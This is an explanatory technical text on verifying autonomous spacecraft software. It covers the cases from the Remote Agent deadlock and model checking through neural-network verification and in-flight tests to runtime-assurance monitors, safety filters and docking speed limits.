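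### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The team noticed a problem at seven the next morning. SpaceDaily reported that the first sign was Remote Agent's failure to shut down the ion engine as expected. Its executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. Controllers collected diagnostic data and halted the experiment that afternoon.

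Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had missed a signal that arrived after it checked its counter but just before it went to sleep, as the daemon could have done. SPIN had found the same mistake in another part of the executive in 1997, but it had not found this one before the flight because programmers wrote the faulty code after that analysis. Havelund and colleagues explain that in 1997 they aimed to evaluate the method, and that they had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole program.

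Ground tests had missed the error too. JPL had run more than 300 hours of system-level tests on its flight testbed, and Muscettola, a member of the experiment team, told McHale that the program had run about 3,000 times on Earth without showing the bug. By the rule of three, that record would suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000 runs, yet the software failed within its first day in control of the spacecraft. The ground runs probably did not represent the flight, though the failure could also have been bad luck. The testers did not control the order in which tasks ran, which depends on details such as what else the processor is doing.

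The team found the cause by late afternoon on the day of the failure and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. Programmers had written a correction, but mission managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

On the same Friday, the Ames group began its own experiment to see whether model checking could find the error without help from the people who had already fixed it. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know what the readers suspected, wrote a simplified version in Java. By Sunday morning a new tool, Java PathFinder, had translated this version into a SPIN model, and SPIN had reported the deadlock. However, the readers had recognised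 the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. The experiment therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that one could have found the error in the complete program.

### State explosion

Nobody could simply have given SPIN all of Remote Agent, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. Suppose two tasks have ten steps each and the processor can switch between them after any step. A full run has 20 steps, and choosing which ten belong to the first task determines the order. The number of possible orders is

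20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

With three such tasks it is about 5.6 trillion.

Many of these orders pass through the same states, so a model checker does not have to follow each one separately. Each task can be at one of 11 points, before its first step or after any of its ten, so two tasks have only 121 combined positions. When two steps cannot affect each other, SPIN can also save work by trying them in only one order.

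Even so, ten tasks have about 26 billion combined positions. Variables add to this, and a single 16-bit counter can multiply the number of states by up to 65,536. This growth is called state explosion. *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* describes an aircraft system with too many states for a complete search. A partial search found some subtle errors but could not rule out others.

### Making the model smaller

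Engineers usually keep a model small enough to check by leaving out details that should not affect the property being checked, a step called abstraction. Remote Agent's signal counters could grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states. In the 1999 model, the Ames group made each counter return to zero after two. This changes the model's behaviour slightly. If exactly three signals arrive between two checks, the counter returns to its old value, and the modelled task may sleep when the real one would not.

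An abstraction like this can produce a false alarm, which engineers can discover by comparing the reported steps with the real code. A more dangerous abstraction removes the behaviour that causes an error, so the search misses it. The group had made its 1997 simplifications informally, without proving that they preserved errors. Every error it found in the model also existed in the LISP code, but finding none would have been much weaker evidence about the program.

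The group later built a tool that makes such simplifications more safely. The reduced model replaces the counter's value with the answers to chosen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the counter still equals the value the task last read. When a signal arrives and the stored answers do not determine the new one, the model checker tries both answers. The reduced model therefore includes everything the original program can do, and may include some extra behaviour. If the search finds no errors, that result also holds for the original program. People still have to choose useful questions and deal with any false alarms caused by the extra behaviour.

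### Proving the parts separately

Another way to limit the number of states is to check each component separately and then combine the results. Engineers give every component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, set out a rule for joining two components when the output of one is the input of the other. Writing *A* for an assumption and *G* for a guarantee:

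If *A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₁, *A*₂ ⇒ ◇*G*₂ and *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂, then *A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₂.

In one example, a rover's detection software reports obstacles, a planner produces routes that avoid them, and a decision-making program picks the shortest route. The planner assumes that the obstacle list is correct, and the decision-making program assumes that the routes are clear. Applying the rule twice shows that valid camera input eventually leads to the shortest clear route.

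The detection software might include a learned component, so the researchers would rely on testing for that part. If the software misses a rock, the rover may hit it even though the proofs about the planner remain valid. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) describes the same weakness in AGREE, a tool that combines contracts automatically. AGREE assumes the lowest-level contracts are true, so a mistake in checking one of them can invalidate the result for the whole system.

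The rule also works only when the dependencies between tasks form a chain. If two tasks each guarantee a signal provided that they receive one from the other, both can satisfy their contracts without ever sending anything. This is the same deadlock that occurred on Deep Space 1, and engineers have to rule it out by examining the two tasks together.

The Mars rover in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) is a larger example, though still a simulation. The researchers based it on public NASA data about Curiosity and added a decision-making program that the real rover does not have. The program drives the rover between waypoints and skips any with too much radiation. The researchers ran a model checker directly on this program and used Dafny to prove that a model of its response to sensor readings never puts the rover at waypoint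 B during high radiation. With another model checker, they showed that commands reached the right part of the rover and always received a reply. No single tool could do all of this, and the researchers left combining the results into one argument for later.

### Contracts for a lunar space station

Gateway was a much more ambitious case because several space agencies and companies were to build its modules and it would be uncrewed for about 11 months of the year. Badger, Strawser and Claunch describe an early version of Gateway's control architecture in *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*. Each subsystem has its own controller, a manager supervises each module, and a vehicle system manager coordinates the whole station.

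Suppose a circuit trips and cuts power to an air monitor. The life-support controller can detect that the monitor has stopped but cannot determine why, while the power controller has data only on the circuit. Both report to the module's manager, which commands life support to stand by while the power controller tries to recover. Contracts specify what each controller may assume about the others. If an assumption is false, a component can stop or switch to a reduced mode that keeps its safety guarantees but gives up some performance.

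The contracts also helped during development. The vehicle manager's developers would have had only simplified versions of other modules until late in the project, but they could check their own software against the behavior specified in those modules' contracts. Each module's builder was responsible for showing that the module met its contract.

The engineers decided against model checking for the station's timelines, the long sequences of tasks that the vehicle manager would carry out. Model checking would have covered every state, but a timeline can have many branches and parallel activities, and Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) name the resulting state explosion as the method's drawback. The engineers instead chose fast simulations with random start times, durations and command failures, plus a few runs on the flight software's test facility. A program called R2U2 checks each simulated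 run against the contracts. Its verdict on each run is exact, but the runs are only a sample of those possible. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) still proposes using model checking during operations, to predict how the station would respond to commands from the ground.

The architecture is unlikely to get that trial at Gateway. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026), NASA now favours a base on the Moon's surface over the station. In April 2026 it ordered the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, to stop work on the habitation module, and in August it announced that three demonstration missions on the lunar surface would use technology from the module. Those missions are meant to test autonomy, among other things, but the complete arrangement of contracts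 and managers has not flown.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a model applies to the flight software only if the two match in every respect that matters to the proof. Remote Agent's model left out most of the LISP program, and the executive kept changing after the analysis. Model checking the code itself, as the Curiosity researchers did for their decision-making program, reduces this mismatch, but the compiler and processor can still have faults that are not visible in the source code.

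The environment can also break an assumption. The simulated Curiosity had a known map and always had enough battery power, but a real rover may have neither. One liveness property required that after setting off for a waypoint, the rover would eventually *believe* it was there. If its wheels slipped and it misjudged its position, the property could hold while the rover was somewhere else. A comparable problem affected Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. The 2021 review by Cardoso and colleagues recounts that engineers had formally verified the robot, but on the station its software could not distinguish a joint-sensor problem from a high torque reading. The control system froze as a precaution and waited for instructions from Houston. The researchers responded by adding onboard monitors that could tell such faults apart.

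Finally, the property may not express what people wanted. A rover that never moves satisfies every requirement to avoid obstacles. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes a more systematic approach for an inspection rover. The team first analysed the hazards, then derived 28 requirements from them and translated these into logic with FRET, a NASA tool that accepts structured English. Writing each requirement precisely exposes ambiguities, but it does not supply requirements that nobody thought of. For example, the software that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander might have passed verification based only on the lander's written requirements.

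Testing also depends on assumptions about the environment and the requirements, so these objections are not a reason to prefer it to proof. Testing does have the advantage of running the real code, sometimes on real hardware, and it can reveal problems that nobody modelled. Proof is clearly better for faults that depend on rare timing, because a proof that a critical section works covers every possible timing of the tasks involved, including timings that never occur on the ground. Thousands of runs of Remote Agent failed to show a mistake that SPIN could expose in seconds once someone had modelled the right few hundred lines of code.

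## Verifying neural networks and generative models

Each error that SPIN found in Remote Agent lay in a few lines of code, which programmers could read and correct. A neural network has no comparable lines to correct, because stored numbers called weights determine what it does. Its program multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function and repeats this for several layers. A training program sets the weights through many small adjustments, and no engineer could explain why a particular weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29.

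The network that turned the InnoCube satellite in 2025 is small. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, where every neuron computes one such sum. The network takes in 39 numbers and puts out three, so it has about 11,000 weights in total.

Software engineers often judge a test campaign by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. A single input fully covers the code for InnoCube's network, because every input goes through the same arithmetic in the same order. The satellite's operators can also load new weights from a file without changing the program, so two controllers with the same code and coverage could turn the satellite in opposite directions.

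Requirements tracing has a similar weakness. Engineers normally link each written requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. InnoCube's operators limited its rotation to 20 degrees per second about any axis. In an ordinary controller, a reviewer could look for the line that enforces this limit. The network's developers instead subtracted points during training whenever the simulated satellite turned faster than 10 degrees per second. This discouraged fast turns, but no weight or group of weights contains the limit. Tracing still works for the software around the network, including the separate monitor that enforced the limit in flight.

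### Data in place of a specification

Developers often use a neural network because they can't write down the rule they want. For instance, there is no precise definition of an unusual rock, but developers can collect pictures of ordinary ground. These pictures then serve as the specification, which is incomplete if they leave out any kind of ordinary ground.

ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a small neural network used by a simulated Mars rover to detect unfamiliar objects. Its developers trained it to compress and then reconstruct patches from 1,200 images of typical terrain. The trained network reconstructs familiar terrain well and unfamiliar objects badly, so the rover reports a patch as novel if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The training images determine what counts as familiar. The developers varied the height of the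 Sun in them; otherwise, the rover might have reported long evening shadows as novel. If enough of the images had contained an unusual rock, the rover might have failed to report similar rocks.

A simulator produced all of these images. Real planetary data are scarce, because rovers have photographed only narrow strips of Mars, and the first mission to a moon has no earlier pictures from its surface. The most useful examples for safety, such as a wheel sinking into soft ground, are the rarest, since operators work hard to avoid such events.

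Simulation can supply as many examples as developers want, but its assumptions become part of the specification. A second network in the ESA study estimated how long the rover's motor electronics would take to warm up. It was trained on warm-up times from an engineering formula, so it could at best reproduce that formula, including its errors. Its estimates were good enough for planning sample collection, but they seemed to require too much time and energy in plans that involved driving, especially in bright sunlight. ESA suggested retraining the network on longer drives and checking how the system estimated solar power.

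The image network also fell short of its specification in the complete system. It was supposed to detect 80% of novel objects, but the simulated rover found only 60 of 108 (56%). Chance is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. A rover sees objects at awkward distances, against different backgrounds and in poor light, and ESA attributed the difference to inaccuracies that appear only when the parts work together. There were false alarms in 5 of 132 images (4%), well below the 16% allowed, so engineers could make the detector more sensitive. However, ESA cautioned that the test terrain was only a three-by-three grid.

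ESA's team chose the test scenarios with a model checker. They listed the conditions they wanted to combine, and the tool searched a simplified model of the rover and its surroundings for a run that matched each combination. Another program converted these runs into inputs for the detailed simulator. A monitor then checked whether the rover had met the requirement and whether the intended conditions had occurred in the simulation. Testers can therefore measure coverage by situations, which is more informative for a network than code coverage. People still have to choose the conditions, so the method can miss a situation that nobody listed.

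KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space and ESA's own technology centre are working on a wider ESA-funded project on verifying machine learning. They will test methods on three applications: finding anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. The partners hope to extend the European handbook on machine learning for space, but they have not yet announced any results.

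### Outside the training range

Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well on cases between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. Some difference between training and operating conditions, called distribution shift, is almost certain in space because no simulator matches flight exactly.

InnoCube's developers prepared for this by varying the simulator during training, changing the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% and the error in its magnetic compensation by up to 25%. They also measured the noise of its sensors in a vacuum chamber and trained with noise 20% larger. If the real satellite falls within these ranges, the network only has to interpolate. The ranges also give engineers a written operating domain for those quantities, but they don't cover effects that nobody thought to vary.

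One possible safeguard is to stop a rover whenever the network's confidence is low. Unfortunately, the usual confidence score can be high when the input is unlike anything in training. Suppose a network sorts pictures of the ground into bedrock and sand, and gives each class a raw score, *b* and *s*. The standard conversion is

confidence in bedrock = *e*ᵇ / (*e*ᵇ + *e*ˢ).

If the bedrock score *b* is 5 and the sand score *s* is 1, the confidence in bedrock is 98%. The formula only compares the two scores. It doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the training pictures, so a photograph of ice would also receive percentages for bedrock and sand that add up to 100.

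Moving further from the training data can even raise the confidence. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If such a network adds no constants to its sums, doubling every input doubles both raw scores. They become 10 and 2, and the confidence rises to 99.97%, although only the picture's brightness has changed. Developers can adjust the scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but they have to do this with the data they have, so the adjustment may not hold at a new landing site.

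A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs does not rely on the first network's confidence, but it is often a learned component too. ESA built its novelty detector to find scientific targets. Engineers could use the same technique to recognise conditions outside the operating domain, although a detector that missed 44% of those conditions would provide weak protection.

General-purpose models can reduce the need for planetary training data. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, to guide a rover. The model receives a written description of ground the rover can cross and scores every pixel of a camera image against it. The system turns these scores into a map of safe speeds, and a conventional planner finds the quickest route. Ku and colleagues gave the model no special training for the task and tested it on a physical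 rover indoors and off-road, on 200 simulated terrains with Mars and Moon rovers, and on real planetary images.

The method assumes that ground that looks like loose sand will behave like it. That is often reasonable, but NASA's Spirit rover got stuck permanently in 2009 after its wheels broke through a crust into soft material underneath. A model that scores terrain by its appearance could easily give such a crust a high score.

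### Putting bounds on a network

Neural-network verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a range, for example that a controller never commands more than a certain torque. The simplest method computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer, from the lowest and highest values of each input.

Consider a tiny network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. Two neurons each calculate ReLU(*x*), and the output is the difference between them:

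*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The true output is always 0. The interval method first finds that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. It then combines the extremes. The largest difference is 1 − 0 = 1 and the smallest is 0 − 1 = −1, so

−1 ≤ *y* ≤ 1.

These bounds are correct but much too wide, because the method ignores the neurons' shared input, which prevents one from being at 1 while the other is at 0. If the requirement were that *y* stay below 0.5, the network would satisfy it, but the method would fail to prove it. A failed proof of this kind is therefore no evidence of a fault. In a larger network, the bounds usually get looser from one layer to the next.

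Engineers can recover precision by splitting the input range. For *x* between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5, and the upper half of the range gives the same result. With 100 equal pieces, the bounds shrink to ±0.01. Splitting takes little computation for one input, but InnoCube's network has 39, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations.

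A better method keeps a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is simply *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* = 0, and the bounds are exact. The difficulty comes when the range includes negative numbers, because ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line matches it. For *x* between −1 and 1, two parallel lines can enclose it:

*x*/2 ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ *x*/2 + 1/2

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels the *x* terms and shows that *y* is at most 1/2. By the same reasoning, it is at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the interval method's −1 to 1, though still not exact.

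To get an exact answer, a verifier can treat the two sides of the bend separately. Both neurons give 0 when *x* is negative and *x* when it is positive, so the difference is 0 in both cases. But every neuron whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 128 hidden neurons for a small free-flying robot. A ReLU network of that size could have up to 2¹²⁸ cases (a 39-digit number).

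Verification programs avoid most of these cases in practice. Over a small range of inputs, many neurons stay on one side of the bend, and rough bounds are often enough to settle the rest. A typical program starts with straight-line bounds and splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, so an exact proof may be easy for one network and impractical for another of the same size. InnoCube's network uses a smooth curve instead of ReLU, so a verifier has to enclose the curve between bounds and can't reach an exact answer by splitting at the bends.

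A proof about one decision is also much weaker than a proof about a manoeuvre. InnoCube's controller acts once a second, and each action changes the next input. To show that a 60-second turn never exceeds the rate limit, a verifier has to propagate bounds through the network and a model of the satellite's motion 60 times. If each step widened the bounds by 10%, the final range would be about 300 times as wide as the initial one.

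Networks that process camera images are harder still to verify. One small patch from ESA's rover study contains 37,632 input values. Arguably a bigger problem is that a requirement such as "report every dangerous rock" cannot be translated into ranges of pixel values. A verifier can prove that slightly brightening a given picture will not change the network's answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

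### Learned components in flight

Three recent tests put neural networks to work on spacecraft or robots in space, with very different amounts of authority.

| Test | What the network produced | Time in use | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPSTONE, near the Moon, reported 2024 | A proposed manoeuvre | Two experiments | A separate check of the manoeuvre |
| Astrobee, inside the International Space Station, May 2025 | Force and torque commands | About seven minutes | The robot's standard controller |
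| InnoCube, in Earth orbit, October to December 2025 | Torque commands for three wheels | Up to 15 minutes at a time | Controller switched off, satellite left to drift |

CAPSTONE is a small satellite in an elongated orbit around the Moon. Its operator, Advanced Space (2024), tested a neural network that designs the small burns needed to stay in such an orbit. The first experiment failed because of an incorrect file path, an error that the onboard software handled safely. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre and a program called Safety Check validated it. Advanced Space did not report any engine burn based on the result, or any figures for its accuracy.

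The arrangement is still attractive, because checking a manoeuvre can be much easier than finding one. A conventional program could calculate where a proposed burn would take the satellite and reject the burn if the orbit was bad, however the burn had been chosen. Engineers have to give such a check bad manoeuvres to find out how well it works, but the company reported only one manoeuvre, which passed.

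Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves around the space station using electric fans. The US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its standard controller with a neural network trained by trial and error on 10,000 simulated robots at once. Training began with a fixed half-metre move and became more varied over 22 levels. In the training simulator, the finished network came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target in about 92% of trials, compared with about 10% for a network trained without these levels. The robot then used the finished network in its flight test.

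*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 27 May 2025 in which the robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way and moved half a metre. It stayed within tolerance throughout, but was less accurate than the standard controller would be expected to be. Its first attempt to dock again failed. The onboard software detected that the position error was too large and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded even though contact with the robot dropped out.

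The network may not have caused the failure. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its position, but their data can't show whether it had. The test gives better evidence about the fallback than about the network, because the fallback worked in a failure that nobody had staged. The conditions were favourable, though, since a light robot in a cabin, unlike a lander, can hover until someone decides what to do next.

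InnoCube's network had a harder task in one respect, because the satellite had faults that the simulator lacked. The reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning the other way, sometimes ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after starting. They also responded badly at low speeds, and their measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The developers deliberately left these effects out of the simulator to see whether the network could handle them anyway.

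The team first tested the network on 30 October 2025, during a ground station pass. Operators had tightened the safety limits before that test, so the team afterwards retrained the network to respect them. The retraining took a billion more simulated decisions, or about 32 years' worth at one per second. In two series of tests that December, the new version turned the satellite 13 times, each time to within 1 degree of its target. The turns took between 44 and 124 seconds to settle, and all but one were slower than in simulation. The network therefore tolerated the unexpected wheel behaviour, but the simulator predicted the length of turns poorly.

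The satellite's conventional controller met the same 1-degree target in only 5 of 13 turns, but the mission never needed such accuracy and nobody had tuned the controller for it. The satellite calculated its orientation by adding up readings from its gyroscopes, without using a star tracker or any other precise outside reference, so the tests could not reveal a slow drift in those readings.

If the 13 turns were independent and representative of future turns, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 21%. The fallback never had to act, so the flight is little evidence of how it would perform in a real failure. Djebko and colleagues call for more research on formal verification to complement it, and Chapin and colleagues say that learned controllers still need verifiable safety guarantees. In both tests, safety depended mainly on keeping runs short and having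 a harmless state to fall back to.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

Perseverance's human drivers normally plan a route by placing waypoints on images of the ground, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, a general-purpose model placed the initial waypoints. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The second drive took two and a half hours.

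The model was Claude, a commercial model that can interpret images and write programs. JPL's engineers gave it orbital photographs, terrain slope data and background material from years of rover driving. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic, Claude's developer, also reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised it. Claude wrote the path as commands in Rover Markup Language, the format that rover drivers use.

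The model was only a decision aid, because people decided whether to send the commands.

Putting bounds on every output of a model this large is impractical, so JPL checked the particular route it had produced. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. That figure counts the quantities checked for these drives, not different routes or conditions. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic also mentions predicting the rover's position and any hazards along the way, but a hazard missing from the terrain data could be missing from the simulation too.

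The rover drivers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital ones, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely. The model had not seen the ground-level photographs, which is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that it used the same imagery as human planners. JPL also said the model created the route without their input, but this applies only to the draft, which the drivers corrected before the rover drove it.

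Perseverance also has navigation software, AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. A safe drive therefore depended on the model, the simulator, the drivers and AutoNav, so the outcome alone can't show how good the original route was. A mediocre route might have succeeded because AutoNav avoided a rock, or the ground might have been so easy that a good route wasn't needed.

The two drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route in the right format, and that its output can pass through JPL's normal checks and reach Mars. But they provide almost no evidence about reliability. A planning process that failed half the time would still complete two drives in a row one time in four. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a different route each time. A new version of the model would also need to be tested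 again.

JPL could learn much more from tests on the ground. Engineers could give the model terrain that human drivers had already assessed, without showing it the drivers' routes, and count how often it chose ground the drivers had rejected. Perseverance's 45 kilometres of driving would provide plenty of test cases, as long as engineers excluded any that appeared in the model's background material. They could also deliberately insert bad waypoints to see whether the simulator or the reviewers catch them. These tests would show how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the checks.

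They would also help test the main claimed benefit. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate the model will halve route-planning time. That is plausible, but it is a forecast published by the company that sells the model, and the saving depends on how much checking the routes still need.

The rover team does not seem to have used the model routinely for planning since then. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was exploring the use of generative models to propose how AutoNav should follow the many legs of a longer route. A correction like the December one at the sand ripples would be harder to make on such a route, because drivers have ground-level pictures only of places near enough for the rover to have photographed. For the later legs, they would often have to rely on the same orbital images as the model.

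## Onboard monitors and fault protection

The neural networks on Astrobee and InnoCube both flew with conventional software that could take control away from them. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. "Untrusted" means that nobody has enough evidence to rely on the controller alone. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor and the backup controller, which are usually much simpler than the network.

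Fault protection is older than onboard monitoring and broader, because it covers broken hardware as well as bad decisions. Both methods depend on accurate information about what the spacecraft is doing, and several accidents began when that information was wrong.

### One cycle of a monitor

Suppose a neural network steers a spacecraft towards a space station. Several times a second, the onboard software repeats these steps:

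1. Navigation software combines sensor readings into a state estimate, its best calculation of the spacecraft's distance, speed and orientation.
2. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as a short thruster burst.
3. The monitor tests whether the spacecraft could still reach safety after carrying out that command.
4. If it could, the command goes to the thrusters. If it could not, a trusted backup takes over and brakes.
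5. Once the backup has restored enough margin, the monitor may return control to the network.

The test in step 3 has to look ahead because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. An explicit monitor uses a formula that defines the acceptable states. An implicit monitor simulates the vehicle's path over the next seconds or minutes and checks whether it stays within limits. An implicit monitor works even when nobody can write down a formula, but it takes more computing and is only as reliable as its simulation.

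Some backups can only prevent harm. On InnoCube, for example, the fallback was to switch the network off and let the satellite drift. Other backups are simpler controllers that can finish the task.

The monitor can also cause problems by returning control too soon. If it took over at 0.9 metres per second and gave control back at 0.89, the network might accelerate at once, and control could alternate between the network and the backup every few seconds, using up propellant. Engineers therefore set the return threshold well below the takeover threshold, or require a minimum time under the backup. After repeated interventions, the backup should probably stay in control until people have examined the data.

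### How fast may a spacecraft approach?

The safety test for docking can be a single line. Let *d* be the distance to the station, *v* the closing speed and *a* the braking that the thrusters can provide. A spacecraft that brakes steadily travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, so it stops in time if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With braking of 0.02 m/s² and 25 metres to go, 2*ad* is 1, and the spacecraft may approach at up to 1 m/s.

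This assumes that braking starts immediately. If detection and response take a time *t*, the spacecraft travels a further *vt* first:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*.

For a delay of five seconds this becomes 5*v* + 25*v*² ≤ 25, which lowers the limit to about 0.9 m/s. The calculation still assumes constant speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate the vehicle towards the station. The distance estimate may also be wrong. The table adds these allowances one at a time.

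| Assumption | Highest safe speed at 25 metres |
|---|---|
| Full braking begins at once | 1.00 m/s |
| Braking begins after five seconds at constant speed | 0.90 m/s |
| The controller accelerates at 0.02 m/s² during those five seconds | 0.81 m/s |
| The true distance may also be 5 metres less than the estimate | 0.71 m/s |

Each allowance makes the monitor safer but causes it to interrupt more approaches that would have ended well. Even the strictest limit depends on the thrusters working. If half of them failed, braking from 0.71 m/s would take about 25 metres, leaving no margin for the delay or the distance error.

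The formula simplifies docking in other ways. It allows no speed at zero distance, but a real monitor has to permit a gentle final contact. It also ignores orbital motion, which has little effect over a minute but a large one over an hour. Two spacecraft at rest relative to each other usually start to drift, so after braking, the backup should move the spacecraft into an orbit that stays clear of the station even if the thrusters never fire again.

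### Switches, filters and cages

The simplest form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace to a 2001 paper by Sha. A decision module gives control to a verified backup whenever the system nears the edge of its safe region. In the docking example, the network would fly without intervention up to 0.71 m/s, and then the backup would take full control and brake. This design is easy to analyse because only one controller acts at a time, but the abrupt switch interrupts the task.

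A filter corrects the network's command instead of replacing the network. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For docking with immediate braking, a suitable function is

*h* = 2*ad* − *v*².

The filter lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Formally, it requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where *k* is a constant the engineers choose. If *u* is the commanded braking, distance falls at the rate *v* and speed falls at the rate *u*, so *h* changes at the rate 2*v*(*u* − *a*). Substituting this into the condition gives the least braking the filter will accept:

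*u* ≥ *a* − *kh*/2*v*.

With *k* at 0.1 per second and the spacecraft again at 25 metres, the filter permits acceleration of up to 0.055 m/s² at a speed of 0.5 m/s. If the thrusters can manage only 0.02 m/s², the filter does not interfere at this speed. At 0.9 m/s, it requires braking of at least 0.009 m/s². It substitutes that value if the network's command is to coast, and passes a command for stronger braking unchanged. At 1 m/s, it requires braking at the full 0.02 m/s². As long as the estimate is right and the thrusters work, *h* never falls below zero.

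Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the permitted command closest to the network's command. It can enforce many limits at once, such as speed, pointing and fuel, whereas a switch generally handles only one or a few and often intervenes earlier than necessary. However, the optimiser is harder to verify than a switch. If the limits conflict and no command satisfies them all, the spacecraft still needs a backup.

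The methods engineers can use depend partly on what the network controls. In Hobbs and colleagues' flight test, the network chose the direction a satellite should point, and other software turned the satellite. A monitor on the network's output can change or reject a direction, but it can't directly limit the torque or speed of the turn. Even if two directions are safe, the turn between them might sweep a sensor across the Sun.

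The European counterpart is the safety cage, described in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). A safety cage is an architecture that limits what a learned component can cause, whatever its output. It separates warning states from catastrophic ones, so the protection can act before the system reaches a catastrophic state. At 25 metres in the docking example, the warning states would begin at 0.71 m/s, and above 1 m/s a collision would be unavoidable. The cage is a plan for the whole system around the network, and it could use either a switch or a filter to enforce its boundary. The idea began outside spaceflight, and the handbook's references include a 1991 paper on a "safety bag" for Elektra, a railway signalling system.

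ECSS intends the handbook for all kinds of space programmes but excludes software in the highest criticality category, where a failure could be catastrophic. A cage is therefore not yet a recognised way to let a neural network control a crewed landing.

### What the tests have shown

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme trained spacecraft control software by trial and error. Researchers later adapted that work into the network that Hobbs and colleagues tested in orbit, where it kept the satellite's sensor pointed far enough away from the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues left a full account of the runtime-assurance part, which they call the guardrail, to a later paper. The published results therefore provide more evidence about the network than about how well a guardrail would correct it.

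The team does report results for a second kind of monitor, a watchdog that predicts when the network will perform badly. It is a statistical model that reads the network's internal values, and the team fitted it to simulation results before applying it to flight data. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite stopped pointing within 30 degrees of its target. The predicted performance had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

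Six minutes is a useful warning, but this was an easy case. The network had correctly turned away from its target because the Sun was getting too close, and a conventional program could have predicted that conflict from the Sun's position. The watchdog also rated the situation as similar to those in its simulations, so the flight did not test it on an unfamiliar failure, when operators would need it most.

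Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a monitor that would check every command from a small satellite's onboard AI. Its six rules cover spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the network's own uncertainty. If a command breaks a rule, the monitor either blocks it or flags it and substitutes a safe action, depending on severity. Seven temporal-logic properties add requirements on behavior over time, such as staying in safe mode until recovery is confirmed.

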